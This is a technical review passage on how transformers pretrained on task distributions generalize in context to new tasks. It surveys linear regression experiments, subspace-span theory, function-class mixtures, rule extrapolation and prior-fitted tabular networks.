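Networks that specialized in a narrow cap were more accurate than ordinary least squares on short prompts from that cap. Least squares uses no prior and picks the vector that best fits the examples. Five noiseless examples determine only half of the ten dimensions, so least squares has an expected squared error of about 0.5 if it sets the rest to zero. Always guessing the pole of a 15° cap gives a squared error of at most 0.07 without any examples.

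On long prompts, the network trained on the 15° cap was less accurate than least squares. Networks beyond the transition performed much like least squares on prompts of any length, except that their error did not fall to exactly zero after ten examples. Goddard and colleagues also found that, for narrow caps, the network first used only the part of each input that points along the pole and learned to use the other directions later in training.

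Networks trained on caps of about 45° or more also generalized to vectors shorter than one, although every training vector had length one. The convex hull of a wide cap contains these shorter vectors, so each is a weighted average of training vectors. A Bayesian predictor would still get them wrong on long, noisy prompts because its posterior does not settle on that average, as with the two coins when the true bias is 0.6. If the true vector has length 0.5, the posterior concentrates near the vector of length one in the same direction, which gives a squared error of 0.25.

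The networks may still not have learned least squares in full. Doubling all the targets doubles the least-squares estimate, whatever the targets' original size. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer trained on least-squares problems was brittle when the targets came from an unfamiliar distribution, while gradient descent was not.

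To see how the number of tasks interacts with their spread, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks on fixed lists of 4 to 2,048 vectors from the same 12 caps, with four networks for each combination of list length and cap. They divided each error by the largest possible error and counted anything below 1% as good. Networks trained on too few tasks failed even on new vectors inside the cap. Those trained on more tasks from a narrow cap succeeded inside it but not outside, and those trained on many tasks from a wide cap succeeded everywhere. Spreading a short list over a wider cap could make performance inside the cap worse, probably because it left larger gaps between tasks.

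### Subspaces and their span

For a simpler network, we can work out exactly which tasks left out of pretraining it can solve. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, do this using the span of the training tasks, which is the set of all tasks we can make by scaling and adding them.

They introduce the idea with curves. They trained a small transformer with the same design as GPT-2 on multiples of a single cosine wave. Its error grew as the test curves mixed in two waves of other frequencies. They trained another on multiples of each of the three waves, but never mixed waves within a prompt. This model still predicted mixtures of the waves with negligible error.

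The theory replaces the waves with regression vectors drawn from subspaces, which are flat sets through the origin, such as lines or planes. In the first setting, all training vectors come from a Gaussian on one subspace with r dimensions. In the second, half of them come from another subspace at right angles to it. The test vectors come from a subspace at an angle θ to the first, tilted towards the other. If r is 1, the training tasks in the second setting lie on the horizontal and vertical axes, and at θ = 45° the test tasks lie on the diagonal, where the training density is zero.

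The network is a single layer of linear attention, with the weights that minimize its training loss. Like the single-layer network of Zhang and colleagues, it averages the products of inputs and targets to get a rough estimate of the task vector w, then multiplies that estimate by a fixed matrix. As the prompts get longer, the estimate approaches w and the matrix approaches a projection onto the span of the training tasks, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in the span and removes the rest.

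When training covers both subspaces, their span contains every test vector, so the projection removes nothing and the error approaches the noise variance at every angle. When training covers only the first subspace, the projection removes the part of w that points into the second. This leaves an excess error of r sin²θ, which more examples in the prompt do not reduce. With r = 5, the excess is 1.25 at 30° and 5 at 90°, where the network does no better than always predicting zero.

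With both subspaces in training, Kwon and colleagues also bound how many examples the layer needs. If training and test prompts have the same length n, the excess error is below δ once

n > rc/δ − c, where c = 2(r + σ²) + 1.

With r = 5 and no noise, reaching an error of 0.5 takes 100 examples, and 0.05 takes nearly 1,100. In the 20-dimensional experiments, least squares would find the vector exactly from 20 examples. The theorem therefore describes a learner that extends its method reliably to new tasks but needs many more examples than least squares. The result also holds for any number of subspaces at right angles to one another, though c grows with the number of subspaces.

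### A coarser prior

An exact Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the two subspaces would fail on the tasks between them. At 45°, with noise and a long prompt, its estimate would settle near one subspace and miss half of the task vector's squared length. Linear attention succeeds because it is too simple to represent this prior. Kwon and colleagues show that the optimal layer depends on the training tasks only through their covariance, which describes how much each weight varies and how the weights vary together.

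Tasks split evenly between the horizontal and vertical axes have the same covariance as a round Gaussian over the whole plane with half the variance. The layer cannot distinguish these two training distributions, so it treats tasks on the empty diagonal as if pretraining had covered them. Turnbull and Simon gave a similar explanation for networks that generalize from a short list of tasks. In both cases, the network behaves as if it had a smoother prior than the true one, because it does not use the statistics that would reveal the gaps.

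A full transformer can represent finer detail, so this argument does not necessarily apply to it. But the GPT-2-style networks in Kwon and colleagues' experiments followed the same pattern. Their error was close to zero at all angles after training on two subspaces and matched r sin²θ after training on one.

To avoid a degenerate distribution, Kwon and colleagues gave the training vectors a variance of 0.00001 in every direction, and they added no noise to the targets. Every task therefore had positive density under the training distribution, and an exact Bayesian predictor would have recovered any vector from 20 examples. The success on two subspaces is consistent with exact Bayesian prediction, but the failure on one subspace is not. The model probably failed because the 15 missing directions together contributed only 0.00015 to the squared error, so learning them would barely have reduced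 the loss.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, extended the result to tests outside the span of several training subspaces, where the excess error is q sin²θ and q is the dimension of the span. They conclude that networks appear to extrapolate only when the test tasks lie in the span of the training tasks. They call this a fundamental limitation of in-context learning, which is a broad claim given that their evidence is a proof about linear attention and experiments with one small transformer design.

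The 2026 paper also found that training on two partly overlapping subspaces is faster than training on a single Gaussian over the same span. The shared directions occur in both groups of tasks, so the network learns them first and then quickly learns the others. By an approximate calculation, overlap shortens the main delay by up to 17%, with the largest reduction when the two subspaces share about a sixth of their directions. Without overlap, the delay is no shorter, but the network can still generalize across the span.

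### Why the span does not explain the cap

The span of the training tasks cannot explain the transition at 120°, because even a 15° cap contains ten linearly independent vectors and so spans all ten dimensions. The theory also assumes that the training tasks average to zero, but the vectors in a cap do not. Under the theory's formula, reversing the sign of every target reverses the prediction, so a task and its opposite have the same error. The networks that Goddard and colleagues trained on narrow caps failed at the opposite pole, so they must have used information about the cap that the formula leaves out.

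The span of the training tasks is a better guide to failure than to success. A simple linear estimator can reach the tasks in the span, but a more flexible network may learn either that estimator or a specialized one. Goddard and colleagues cite a study by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on task vectors at right angles to all those in training, as the theory of subspaces predicts.

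The simple rule about spans may also hold only for tasks whose answer is a single number. *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (2024) studied single-layer linear transformers that output a whole vector, and found that their behaviour on shifted tasks was subtler than results for single numbers suggest. It gives a different condition on task diversity that is necessary and sufficient for those networks to generalize.

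### Regions that are rare but not missing

Training tasks can also include a direction but vary little along it. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* derives the exact error of linear attention when training and test tasks have different covariances. In one 120-dimensional example, the training tasks vary most along the first dimension and progressively less along the others. Adding pretraining tasks steadily lowered the error on test tasks that matched the training distribution, but could raise it on poorly matched ones. The paper's measure of how well the two distributions match also predicted the performance of nonlinear transformers.

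Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, examined how quickly the pretraining density should fall as tasks get further from the common ones. A Gaussian falls very fast, whereas a Student's t distribution has heavier tails, so it gives more probability to extreme tasks. The paper bounds a Bayesian predictor's error after T examples by a quantity whose main term is proportional to log(1/π(θ\*))/T, where π is the prior density and θ\* is the true task.

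Suppose tasks are single numbers and the prior has mean zero and variance one. For a true task of 10, log(1/π) is about 51 nats under a Gaussian prior but only 9.7 under a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. The main term therefore reaches a given size with about a fifth as many examples under the t prior. For a more typical task of 1.5, log(1/π) is lower under the Gaussian, at 2.0 nats against 2.8.

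Heavier tails have a drawback when the number of pretraining tasks is limited, because a small sample contains few of the extreme tasks and so represents a heavy-tailed distribution poorly. Azizian and Hasan proved a bound on the gap between performance on the training tasks and on new ones, and the bound gets worse as the tails get heavier. They then trained transformers on regression tasks from Gaussian and t distributions with equal variance, and tested them on tasks shifted away from the centre. With unlimited training tasks, lighter tails were best for small shifts and heavier tails for large ones. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed networks lost their advantage on shifted tasks. Heavier tails also helped with large shifts in a second setting, where the task was to predict a random process that keeps returning to its average.

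This advice assumes that the trained network approximates the Bayesian predictor for its pretraining distribution. In the theory, the error does not shrink to zero when the true task has zero prior density. The networks that Goddard and colleagues trained on wide caps solved such tasks anyway, so a heavy tail is one way to reach distant tasks but is not always necessary.

### How much linearity gives away

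In linear regression, the same arithmetic recovers w from the examples wherever w lies, so training on a cap gives a network ample practice at the method it needs outside the cap. Prompts from outside the cap also resemble the training prompts in most respects. If w has length one and the inputs are standard Gaussian, the noiseless targets have the same distribution for every w, so only the relationship between inputs and targets is new. Even the opposite pole, the farthest point on the sphere from the pole, gives the same prompts as the pole with the sign of every target reversed.

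The cosine waves fit the same pattern. Each wave is curved as a function of the input, but a mixture of them is a weighted sum, and the network has to find only the weights. The same is true of the Hermite polynomials that Kwon and colleagues used in a further experiment, which had the same result.

Goddard and colleagues provide the best evidence that the effect extends beyond such sums. In one experiment, each task was a small neural network with three inputs and 12 weights, whose output is not linear in those weights. When each layer's weights came from a cap on a separate sphere, the transition came at about 135°, much as in noisy linear regression. When all 12 weights came from a cap on one sphere, it came at about 60°. The lower figure is harder to interpret because tasks near the pole resemble one another more than tasks near the equator do, and the main comparison covers only test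 tasks within 90° of the pole. A classification version, with yes-or-no labels instead of numbers, also had its transition at about 135°.

Even in these nonlinear cases, the training and test tasks share one formula and differ only in its parameters, so a network can learn the formula from the region it trains on. It cannot learn the test formula this way when the test tasks come from a different class of functions.

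## Tasks of a kind never seen in pretraining

Suppose half of the pretraining tasks are straight lines and half are cosine waves. The model must then infer from the examples in the prompt both which class the function belongs to and which function in that class it is. A Bayesian predictor averages the two classes' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If the examples come from a third class, it still averages only lines and waves. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether trained transformers have the same limitation.

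### Choosing among known classes

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* tests this averaging in a case where it has an exact formula. The paper trains a transformer on two classes of linear functions of ten inputs, with the first weight always 3 in one class and −3 in the other. At every prompt length, the weights implied by the network's predictions matched the Bayesian estimate for the mixture almost exactly. So we need not suppose that the network first recognizes the class and then solves the task in a separate step.

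Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) found in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* that a network trained on a mixture of function classes loses almost no accuracy by having to choose between them. Their main transformer had 9.5 million weights and trained on about a billion sequences of noiseless examples. In one mixture, half of the functions used all 20 inputs and half used only two. After 16 examples, the network was about as accurate on each class as a network trained on that class alone. Networks trained on only one class did poorly on the other.

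However, the choice was not exactly Bayesian. On functions that used about four inputs, the network's predictions fell between those of the two single-class networks. No function of two inputs can fit 16 such examples exactly, so an exact posterior would rule that class out. The network still gave it some weight, as if the examples contained noise.

### Fitting the wrong class

Yadlowsky and colleagues then trained a transformer on a mixture of lines and cosine waves and tested it on weighted sums of the two. When one part dominated the sum, the network made reasonable predictions from that class. When both parts mattered, its predictions were erratic and had little to do with the examples. By contrast, a network trained only on lines came close to the best-fitting line.

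They also tested waves of extreme frequency. The training frequencies averaged 1, and fewer than one in ten million fell below 0.01 or above 5. The networks handled fairly rare frequencies but failed at extreme ones. An exact Bayesian predictor would identify even these waves from enough examples, because they are within the support of the training distribution, so the networks' failure is a departure from Bayesian prediction. This departure is consistent with the loss identity, because such rare tasks add almost nothing to the training loss.

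Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, give a more specific account of what networks do outside their training classes. They trained three transformers, each on one class of functions with 20 inputs:

- linear functions
- quadratic functions, which are weighted sums of the squared inputs
- two-layer neural networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero.

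They tested each transformer on all three classes. For comparison, they used gradient descent to fit an ordinary model from the transformer's training class to the prompt's examples. Once the prompt was long enough, the transformer's error on unfamiliar classes came close to that of the fitted model.

The shape of the error curves supports this account. On unfamiliar classes, the error of the transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions peaked at exactly 20 examples, as it does for least squares. With 20 examples and 20 weights, least squares can fit every target exactly, including the part that no function in its class explains, but this often takes very large weights. With more examples, the weights shrink again.

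The Bayesian Prism study suggests that a network might resemble gradient descent because gradient descent may be the closest approximation to exact Bayesian prediction that a network of limited size can compute.

How well a known class can do on a new one varies greatly. For standard Gaussian inputs and weights, we can calculate what share of a function's average squared value the best linear or quadratic function explains:

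| Test function | Best linear function | Best quadratic function |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0% | 100% |
| Cubic (weighted sum of cubed inputs) | 60% | 0% |
| Linear plus quadratic | 25% | 75% |
| Two-layer ReLU network | 50% | about 33% |

A transformer that treats a quadratic function as linear therefore does no better than one that always predicts zero, and on short prompts it does worse.

No network learned to solve quadratic or ReLU tasks, even when Wang and colleagues pretrained on up to a million linear functions, far beyond the threshold that Raventós and colleagues had found. The two results are compatible because Raventós and colleagues tested only new linear functions from the same Gaussian used in pretraining, although Wang and colleagues say that their result refutes the earlier one.

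### Which known class wins

Wang and colleagues also trained one transformer on all three classes and tested it on four new classes: square-root functions, cubic functions, sums of a linear and a quadratic function, and neural networks with smooth units. Each time, it did about as well as the best of the three single-class transformers, which was always the one trained on ReLU networks. This is unsurprising because ReLU networks with enough units can approximate almost any continuous function. A good score on an unseen class may therefore show only that one of the training classes was flexible enough to approximate it.

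The test on linear-plus-quadratic functions is especially informative because the network had trained on both parts. If it could add them, 40 noiseless examples would be enough to determine all 40 weights. Instead, it did about as well as the transformer trained only on ReLU networks.

To explain the choice of class, Wang and colleagues analyse an exact Bayesian predictor in a simpler model, where each class is a cluster of linear tasks. The weight vectors of cluster m are scattered around a centre w\_m, and its inputs around a centre μ\_m. The predictor averages the clusters' predictions. For two clusters α and β with prior weights π\_α and π\_β, the ratio of their posterior weights is

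(π\_α / π\_β) × exp(Ψ\_μ + Ψ\_w).

The term Ψ\_μ favours the cluster whose inputs resemble those in the prompt. Ψ\_w depends on the targets, and a theorem states that it favours α whenever α's central function has a lower error on the examples than β's. The theorem's conditions are far too strict, since they can hold only for one-dimensional inputs that all equal 1 or −1. But the conclusion holds more widely. For a long prompt whose inputs vary equally in every direction around zero, Ψ\_w approaches

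(‖w\_β − ŵ‖² − ‖w\_α − ŵ‖²) / (2σ\_w²),

where ŵ is the least-squares fit to the examples and σ\_w² is the variance of the weights within a cluster. The cluster whose centre is nearer to ŵ gains weight, and with such inputs it is also the one with the lower error. If the squared distances are 2 for α and 6 for β, and σ\_w² is 1, the odds in favour of α rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The true function doesn't have to be linear for this to hold. The factor also stays finite as the prompt grows, because every cluster's own estimate approaches ŵ. The choice of cluster therefore matters mainly for short prompts.

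Wang and colleagues checked both effects with four clusters and a ReLU network as the true function. Clusters with lower error received more weight. When the clusters differed only in their inputs, the cluster whose inputs were closest to the prompt's received the most weight. These calculations used the exact formula, so they describe a Bayesian predictor, not a trained transformer.

### New labels for a familiar rule

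Language models can often classify sentences even when the prompt replaces "positive" and "negative" with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". Wang and colleagues argue that the model applies a rule learned in pretraining and then looks up the label in the prompt, rather than learning a new task.

They imitated this with a two-step task. The network had to compute a linear function of the input, round the result to a coarse category, and output the label paired with that category in the prompt. An offset drawn anew for each sequence determined the labels. They trained one network on offsets from 100 to 200, another on 100 to 1,000, and a third on 100 to 2,000. Only the network trained on the widest range succeeded on offsets of 3,000 to 3,100, whose labels it had never seen in training.

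They then replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one. All three networks failed, and the one trained on the most labels did no better than the others, even though the right label was very likely to be in the prompt. To find that label, a network has to identify which earlier examples belong with the query, and a linear rule groups them wrongly.

The language model Llama-3-8B gave similar results. Its accuracy was close to the 10% expected by chance when it had to learn a random linear rule that assigned one of ten labels to each word vector. It did much better when it only had to recall the labels of words repeated from earlier in the prompt. As a control, Wang and colleagues showed that a small transformer could learn such rules after training on them. But the control used vectors with 20 dimensions instead of 4,096, so Llama may have failed partly because its task was harder, not just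 because it was unfamiliar.

### New combinations of familiar terms

These failures seem to conflict with the Bayesian Prism study, whose transformers generalized to unseen classes. Each class was built from ten of the 55 squares and pairwise products of ten inputs. The study compared the network with least squares on all 55 terms and with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero. As the number of training classes grew from 10 to 5,000, the network's error on unseen classes approached that of least squares and then that of Lasso. Its error on the training classes rose, a clear departure from the Bayes-optimal predictor for those classes.

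By a rough calculation, the best-fitting of 5,000 known classes would leave about a tenth of a typical new function unexplained. Least squares on all 55 terms fits the function exactly once the prompt has 55 noiseless examples. A network that performs nearly as well as these methods is therefore not just using the best-fitting known class.

But every new function was a weighted sum of terms the network had seen in training. With 100 training classes, each term already appears in about 18 of them. So the unseen classes can also be treated as parts of a larger family, the weighted sums of all 55 terms, that were left out of training.

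Yadlowsky and colleagues' network could not add lines and waves, although these parts were also familiar. Its training prompts never contained a sum of the two, whereas the terms in the Bayesian Prism study kept appearing in new combinations. This difference cannot fully explain the failure, because Kwon and colleagues' transformer predicted sums of cosine waves after training on each wave separately. Its waves had three fixed frequencies, so it had to find only three weights. Yadlowsky and colleagues' network also had to work out the wave's frequency while separating the wave from the line.

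### Prompts that no training task could produce

Many of these tests have no noise, so the prompt soon becomes impossible under every training task. For example, no linear function of 20 inputs passes exactly through 21 typical examples of a quadratic function. A transformer trained only on linear functions then has no posterior to match, just as there is no posterior over the two trick coins after one head and one tail.

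If we assume a little noise, the forecast depends on the kind of noise. Suppose each trick coin lands the wrong way once in 1,000 tosses. After one head and one tail, the two coins are equally likely, and the forecast for heads is 0.5. If the always-tails coin instead errs only once in 10,000 tosses, the always-heads coin is ten times as likely after the same prompt, and the forecast is 0.91. For coins that never err in training, the two assumptions differ in loss by less than 0.002 bits per toss. The training loss therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either forecast, and which one the network makes depends on its architecture and the course of training.

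Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, show how much the architecture can matter. They trained networks on simple artificial languages, each defined by two rules. In one language, all the *a*'s must come before the *b*'s, and there must be equal numbers of each. They then tested prompts such as *bbaab*, which break the first rule and so have zero probability in training. A network can still satisfy the second rule by adding one *a*.

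| Network | Loss on familiar strings | Equal numbers after an impossible prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 66% |
| xLSTM (a recent extension of the LSTM) | 0.019 | 44% |
| LSTM | 0.019 | 38% |
| Mamba (a design without attention) | 0.019 | 30% |
| Linear model that always ends the string at once | 2.553 | 28% |
| Random guessing | – | 15% |

The first four networks followed both rules on familiar prompts. The transformer had the highest loss of the four but kept the equal-numbers rule most often. Mamba hardly did better than ending the string immediately, which succeeds whenever the prompt already has equal numbers. These accuracies are each network's best during training, averaged over five runs, and they vary considerably between runs.

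The ranking also depends on the language. With nested brackets and parentheses, the transformer followed the unbroken rule 98% of the time and the LSTM 54%. In two languages that required an even number of a's, the LSTM succeeded 86% and 100% of the time, while the transformer did worse than random guessing. The transformer also did worse than guessing on familiar prompts in those languages, so it had never learned the rule.

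Mészáros and colleagues also ask what a rational predictor should do with an impossible prompt. They propose the forecast

Σ α(pᵢ | D) pᵢ(next token | prompt), with α(pᵢ | D) proportional to 2^(−K(pᵢ)) pᵢ(D).

Here D is the pretraining data, and each pᵢ is a predictor that gives a forecast for every prompt, including impossible ones. K(pᵢ) is the length of its shortest program, as before. The weights α depend on D but not on the prompt, so an impossible prompt no longer causes a division by zero. Predictors that differ only on impossible prompts fit the data equally well, so the simpler ones receive more weight.

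Nobody can compute this ideal, and it may not favour the equal-numbers rule. One short program might keep running totals of a's and b's and stop when they are equal. Another might count the first run of a's and then write the same number of b's. The programs agree on every legal string but disagree after *bbaab*. Mészáros and colleagues found some evidence that training favours simple rules, since the transformer learned the order of the letters before it learned to produce equal numbers of them.

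*Transcending Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports a similar success in transformers pretrained to perform implicit Bayesian inference. They generalized by combining rules, even when the posterior was undefined. The paper hypothesizes that the transformers had learned general algorithms instead of only fitting the training mixture.

### Rules learned from indirect evidence

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) trained a two-layer transformer on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update together. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of the cell and its two neighbours are 1. These three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and Gray removed the outcome of one combination from the training loss wherever it occurred. Because the network had to predict four steps ahead from its own earlier predictions, a wrong answer on the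 hidden combination caused errors in visible cells at later steps.

Changing any one of the three inputs reverses the answer, so the hidden case's closest neighbours all have the opposite answer. Gray proves that several standard similarity-based methods must fail for this reason. The transformer recovered the hidden case in only 8 of 80 short runs. In longer runs on the six cases it had never recovered, it succeeded in 47 of 60. This is good evidence that a transformer can learn part of a rule without being shown it. But it learned by changing its weights during training, so this is not in-context learning.

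Gray's second experiment is closer to in-context learning. Each input consists of five numbers a, b, c, d and u. The first four satisfy (a ∘₁ b) ∘₂ c = d, where ∘₁ and ∘₂ are hidden operations from a set of seven. The network had to identify both operations and write out a short calculation that applied them, using u as a new number. Training covered 48 of the 49 ordered pairs of operations, and the test used the remaining pair.

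Gray repeated this, holding out each pair in turn. Accuracy on the held-out pair averaged 41.8% and ranged from 9% to 73%, compared with 88% to 94% on familiar pairs. Nearest-neighbour prediction scored 0% every time, and the best similarity-based method averaged 4.3%. A method that estimated each operation separately from the training data and then tried all 49 pairs scored close to 100% on the seven pairs for which Gray gives detailed results.

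This last method resembles a Bayesian predictor whose prior treats the two operations as independent. The missing pair is an ordinary possibility under that prior, but has zero probability under a prior that lists only the 48 training pairs. The transformer's partial success suggests that it had learned something between the two priors.

### Sampling from a new shape

In *Transformers as In-Context Samplers*, Adibi, Jafari and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer can generate new data that resemble the data in its prompt. They trained a small transformer on points from a drawing of a face with an outline and two eyes but no mouth. When the prompt contained points from a smile-shaped curve, the transformer generated points along that curve.

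They also prove that a transformer with suitable fixed weights can run a diffusion sampler, which starts from a random point z and moves it in small steps towards the data. At time t, between 0 and 1, the sampler gives each prompt point xᵢ a weight proportional to

exp[−‖z − t xᵢ‖² / (2(1 − t)²)].

The sampler then uses the weighted average of the prompt points to choose the next step. Attention can compute this average directly, and the method works for any shape because it takes the shape from the prompt. As t approaches 1, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest point, so the basic sampler can reproduce points from the prompt. Adibi and colleagues acknowledge this and give a smoothed version.

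The trained network may simply have copied its inputs. Its training loss compared the 64 points it predicted with the 2nd to 65th points of the sequence, ignoring their order. A network that output its latest input at each position would produce the 1st to 64th points and so match 63 of the 64 targets. Copying was therefore almost optimal in training, and it would also reproduce the smile. Adibi and colleagues present the result as a picture, without a score or a comparison with copying, so it is weak evidence that the network can sample from a new distribution.

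### Comparing the tests

These results conflict less once we consider whether the network could perform the new task by combining components it learned in pretraining, and how well a simpler method would do.

| Test | Could trained parts build the task? | Simpler method | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yadlowsky and colleagues: line plus wave | Yes, but training never added them | The best line fits part of the curve | Erratic when both parts matter |
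| Wang and colleagues: quadratic after linear training | No | The best linear function explains 0% | Close to a fitted linear function |
| *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*: new sets of terms | Yes, and training combined them in many ways | The nearest known class misses about a tenth | Close to Lasso on all terms |
| Mészáros and colleagues: equal numbers of letters | Yes, but training never broke the other rule | Stopping at once scores 28% | 66% |
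| Gray: new pair of operations | Yes, and each operation appeared in a dozen other pairs | Nearest neighbours score 0% | 42% on average |
| Adibi and colleagues: smile | Copying is enough | Copying traces the curve | Traces the curve |

In the Bayesian Prism study and Gray's second experiment, the training data already contained the same parts in many combinations, so a network could lower its training loss by learning the parts separately. When lines and waves appear only in separate prompts, learning to add them does not lower the loss. Varied combinations are not always necessary, though, since the transformer of Mészáros and colleagues often followed one rule after the prompt had broken the other.

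None of these experiments shows a network using a prompt to solve a task that can't be built from parts it learned in training. The quadratic test is the only one in the table where neither those parts nor a similar class of functions seen in training could help, and the transformer did no better on it than an ordinary linear fit.

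## Choosing a pretraining prior broad enough for real data

The designer of a prior-fitted network (PFN) controls the program that generates its artificial training data, and this program is the prior. If the network fails because its training never covered the parts of a task, the designer can add them. But the network will be used on real datasets from places like hospitals, shops and weather stations, so the prior has to be broad enough for data the designer has never seen.

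### Artificial tables in training, real ones in use

Most PFNs predict one column of a table from the others. TabPFN, the best-known example, trains on tables made from random structural causal models. Each model is a graph in which every variable is computed from its parents plus some noise. To make a table, a program draws a random graph, picks some variables as inputs and one as the label, and computes the variables once for each row. Training hides the labels of some rows, and the network learns to predict them from the rest of the table. *TabClustPFN* (2026) gives the number of training tables as about 130 million.

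In use, the prompt is the labelled rows of a real table instead of an artificial one. A PFN needs only a program that generates samples, whereas most older methods of Bayesian inference need a formula for the probability of the data under each hypothesis. A PFN's prior can therefore be far more complicated.

*Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an Amazon model that keeps the small architecture of the first Mitra but trains on more artificial data from a more varied prior, which combines causal models with rules based on decision trees. On TabArena and TALENT, two large collections of real tables, Mitra-v2 is statistically tied with the two other leading models, TabFM and EXAONE Tabular, and well ahead of TabPFN-3. TabFM has 1.6 billion weights, about 21 times as many as Mitra-v2.

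Kong (2026), in *Mitra-v2*, credits the wider mix of artificial data for the model's lead among single models on TabArena. The similar architecture makes this plausible, but the amount of training data also grew. The default version also fine-tunes eight copies of the network on each new table and combines their predictions. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, its scores measure more than in-context learning. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) points out that TabPFN v2 changed its prior and architecture together, so nobody can say how much the prior contributed.

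Simpler methods are still competitive on some real data. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical tables. Pretrained tabular models performed best as a group, but tree-based methods and tuned neural networks were often better when training or prediction had to use little compute.

According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a PFN works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles draws from the prior. That resemblance is hard to check. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) compared the priors of four models, but had to leave out others whose training data could not be reconstructed and assume the numerical settings for the first Mitra.

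### Poor forecasts inside the prior

Real data doesn't strictly have to resemble the prior for a PFN to predict it well, and resemblance doesn't guarantee good predictions. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that PFNs sometimes generalize beyond the support of their prior and sometimes approximate the Bayesian forecast poorly within it. They regard when and why this happens as an open question.

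In one of their examples, they trained a PFN on coins of random bias, then gave it prompts that contained only heads. Under a uniform prior, the exact forecast of another head rises from 0.67 after one head to 0.95 after twenty. The PFN could not reproduce this rise because it could not count the heads. The original PFN design gives the network no information about the position of each example, since the order should not matter. Attention then averages the examples, and the average of twenty identical vectors equals any one of them. Every coin was in the prior, so the failure came from the architecture. TabPFN v2 works around the problem by adding random noise to the inputs, which makes identical rows different.

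A network may also be undertrained on parts of its prior. Müller and colleagues note that most priors favour simple functions, so most of the training goes into easy datasets. They suggest generating hard datasets more often. Keeping the same prior would then require giving each hard dataset less weight in the loss.

### What more rows can and cannot fix

The first TabPFN was trained on tables of up to 1,023 rows, yet its predictions kept improving on larger ones. An exact Bayesian predictor improves with more data because its posterior settles on the nearest hypothesis in its prior. Nagler (2023) argues in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that this can't explain TabPFN's improvement, because training doesn't make a PFN act like a Bayesian predictor on larger tables than it was trained on.

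Nagler instead splits the PFN's error into variance and bias. Variance arises because another sample of table rows from the same source would give a somewhat different forecast. Bias is the difference between the average forecast over all such samples and the truth.

Adding rows reduces the variance almost automatically. If replacing one of n rows changes the forecast by at most a constant times 1/n, the random part of the error shrinks like 1/√n, and the variance like 1/n. Nagler proves that a one-layer transformer with bounded inputs has this property whatever its parameters, because attention spreads its weight over more rows as the table grows.

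Bias is harder to remove. Suppose the probability that a label is 1 is x², and a method estimates this probability at x = 0 by averaging the labels of rows with x between −0.5 and 0.5. If the inputs are evenly spread, adding more rows brings the forecast closer to 0.083, not to the true value of 0. Averaging only rows with x between −0.1 and 0.1 reduces this error to 0.003. Nagler proves that, for a rich enough set of tasks, the bias can vanish only if distant rows eventually stop affecting the forecast. Attention gives similar rows more weight, but it always gives the others some weight too.

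He tested TabPFN on simulated tables with five inputs, where the probability of the label followed a sine wave. The variance fell in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rows. The bias stopped falling at about 1,000 rows, roughly the limit of the training sizes. When he gave the network only the rows nearest to each query, the bias continued to fall, though the variance rose slightly. His formula for how many rows to keep would select 60 out of 10,000. Since the same network could reduce the remaining bias with a different selection of rows, that bias did not come only from a task missing from the prior. Newer models handle much larger tables, and *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports strong results with 10,000 to 100,000 rows, so the 1,000-row limit may not apply to them.

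### When fitting the inputs spoils the labels

A table's inputs can affect a PFN's forecasts in ways its designer may not intend. In *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) call a prior separable if it draws the distribution of the inputs independently of the rule that maps inputs to labels. Earlier theory usually assumed separable priors. A prior over random causal graphs is not separable, because the same graph generates both the inputs and the labels, so the inputs give evidence about the rule.

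Suppose there are two tasks. In the first, the label is a coin toss with a 0.2 probability of heads, and 20% of the inputs are positive. In the second, both figures are 80%. Within each task, the input has no effect on the label. If the labelled rows leave the two tasks equally likely, the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 before the query's input is considered. A positive input makes the second task four times as likely as the first, so the forecast rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

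Kobialka and colleagues give the general size of this shift as

Cov[p(y | x), p(x)] / E[p(x)],

where the covariance and the average are over the posterior given the labelled rows. In the example it is 0.09/0.5, or 0.18. They prove that standard pretraining targets the forecast that includes the shift. A PFN trained on a small prior with exact answers matched that forecast.

The shift is correct if the real task belongs to the prior, and for typical queries it vanishes as the posterior concentrates on one task. The trouble comes under misspecification. The posterior favours the task with the smallest total KL divergence, which is the divergence for the inputs plus the divergence for the labels given the inputs. A good fit to the inputs can then outweigh a poor fit to the labels. For example, suppose the prior allows only tasks A and B:

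| | Truth | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive inputs | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Label 1, whatever the input | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| KL divergence for inputs (bits) | – | 0.74 | 0 |
| KL divergence for labels (bits) | – | 0 | 0.28 |

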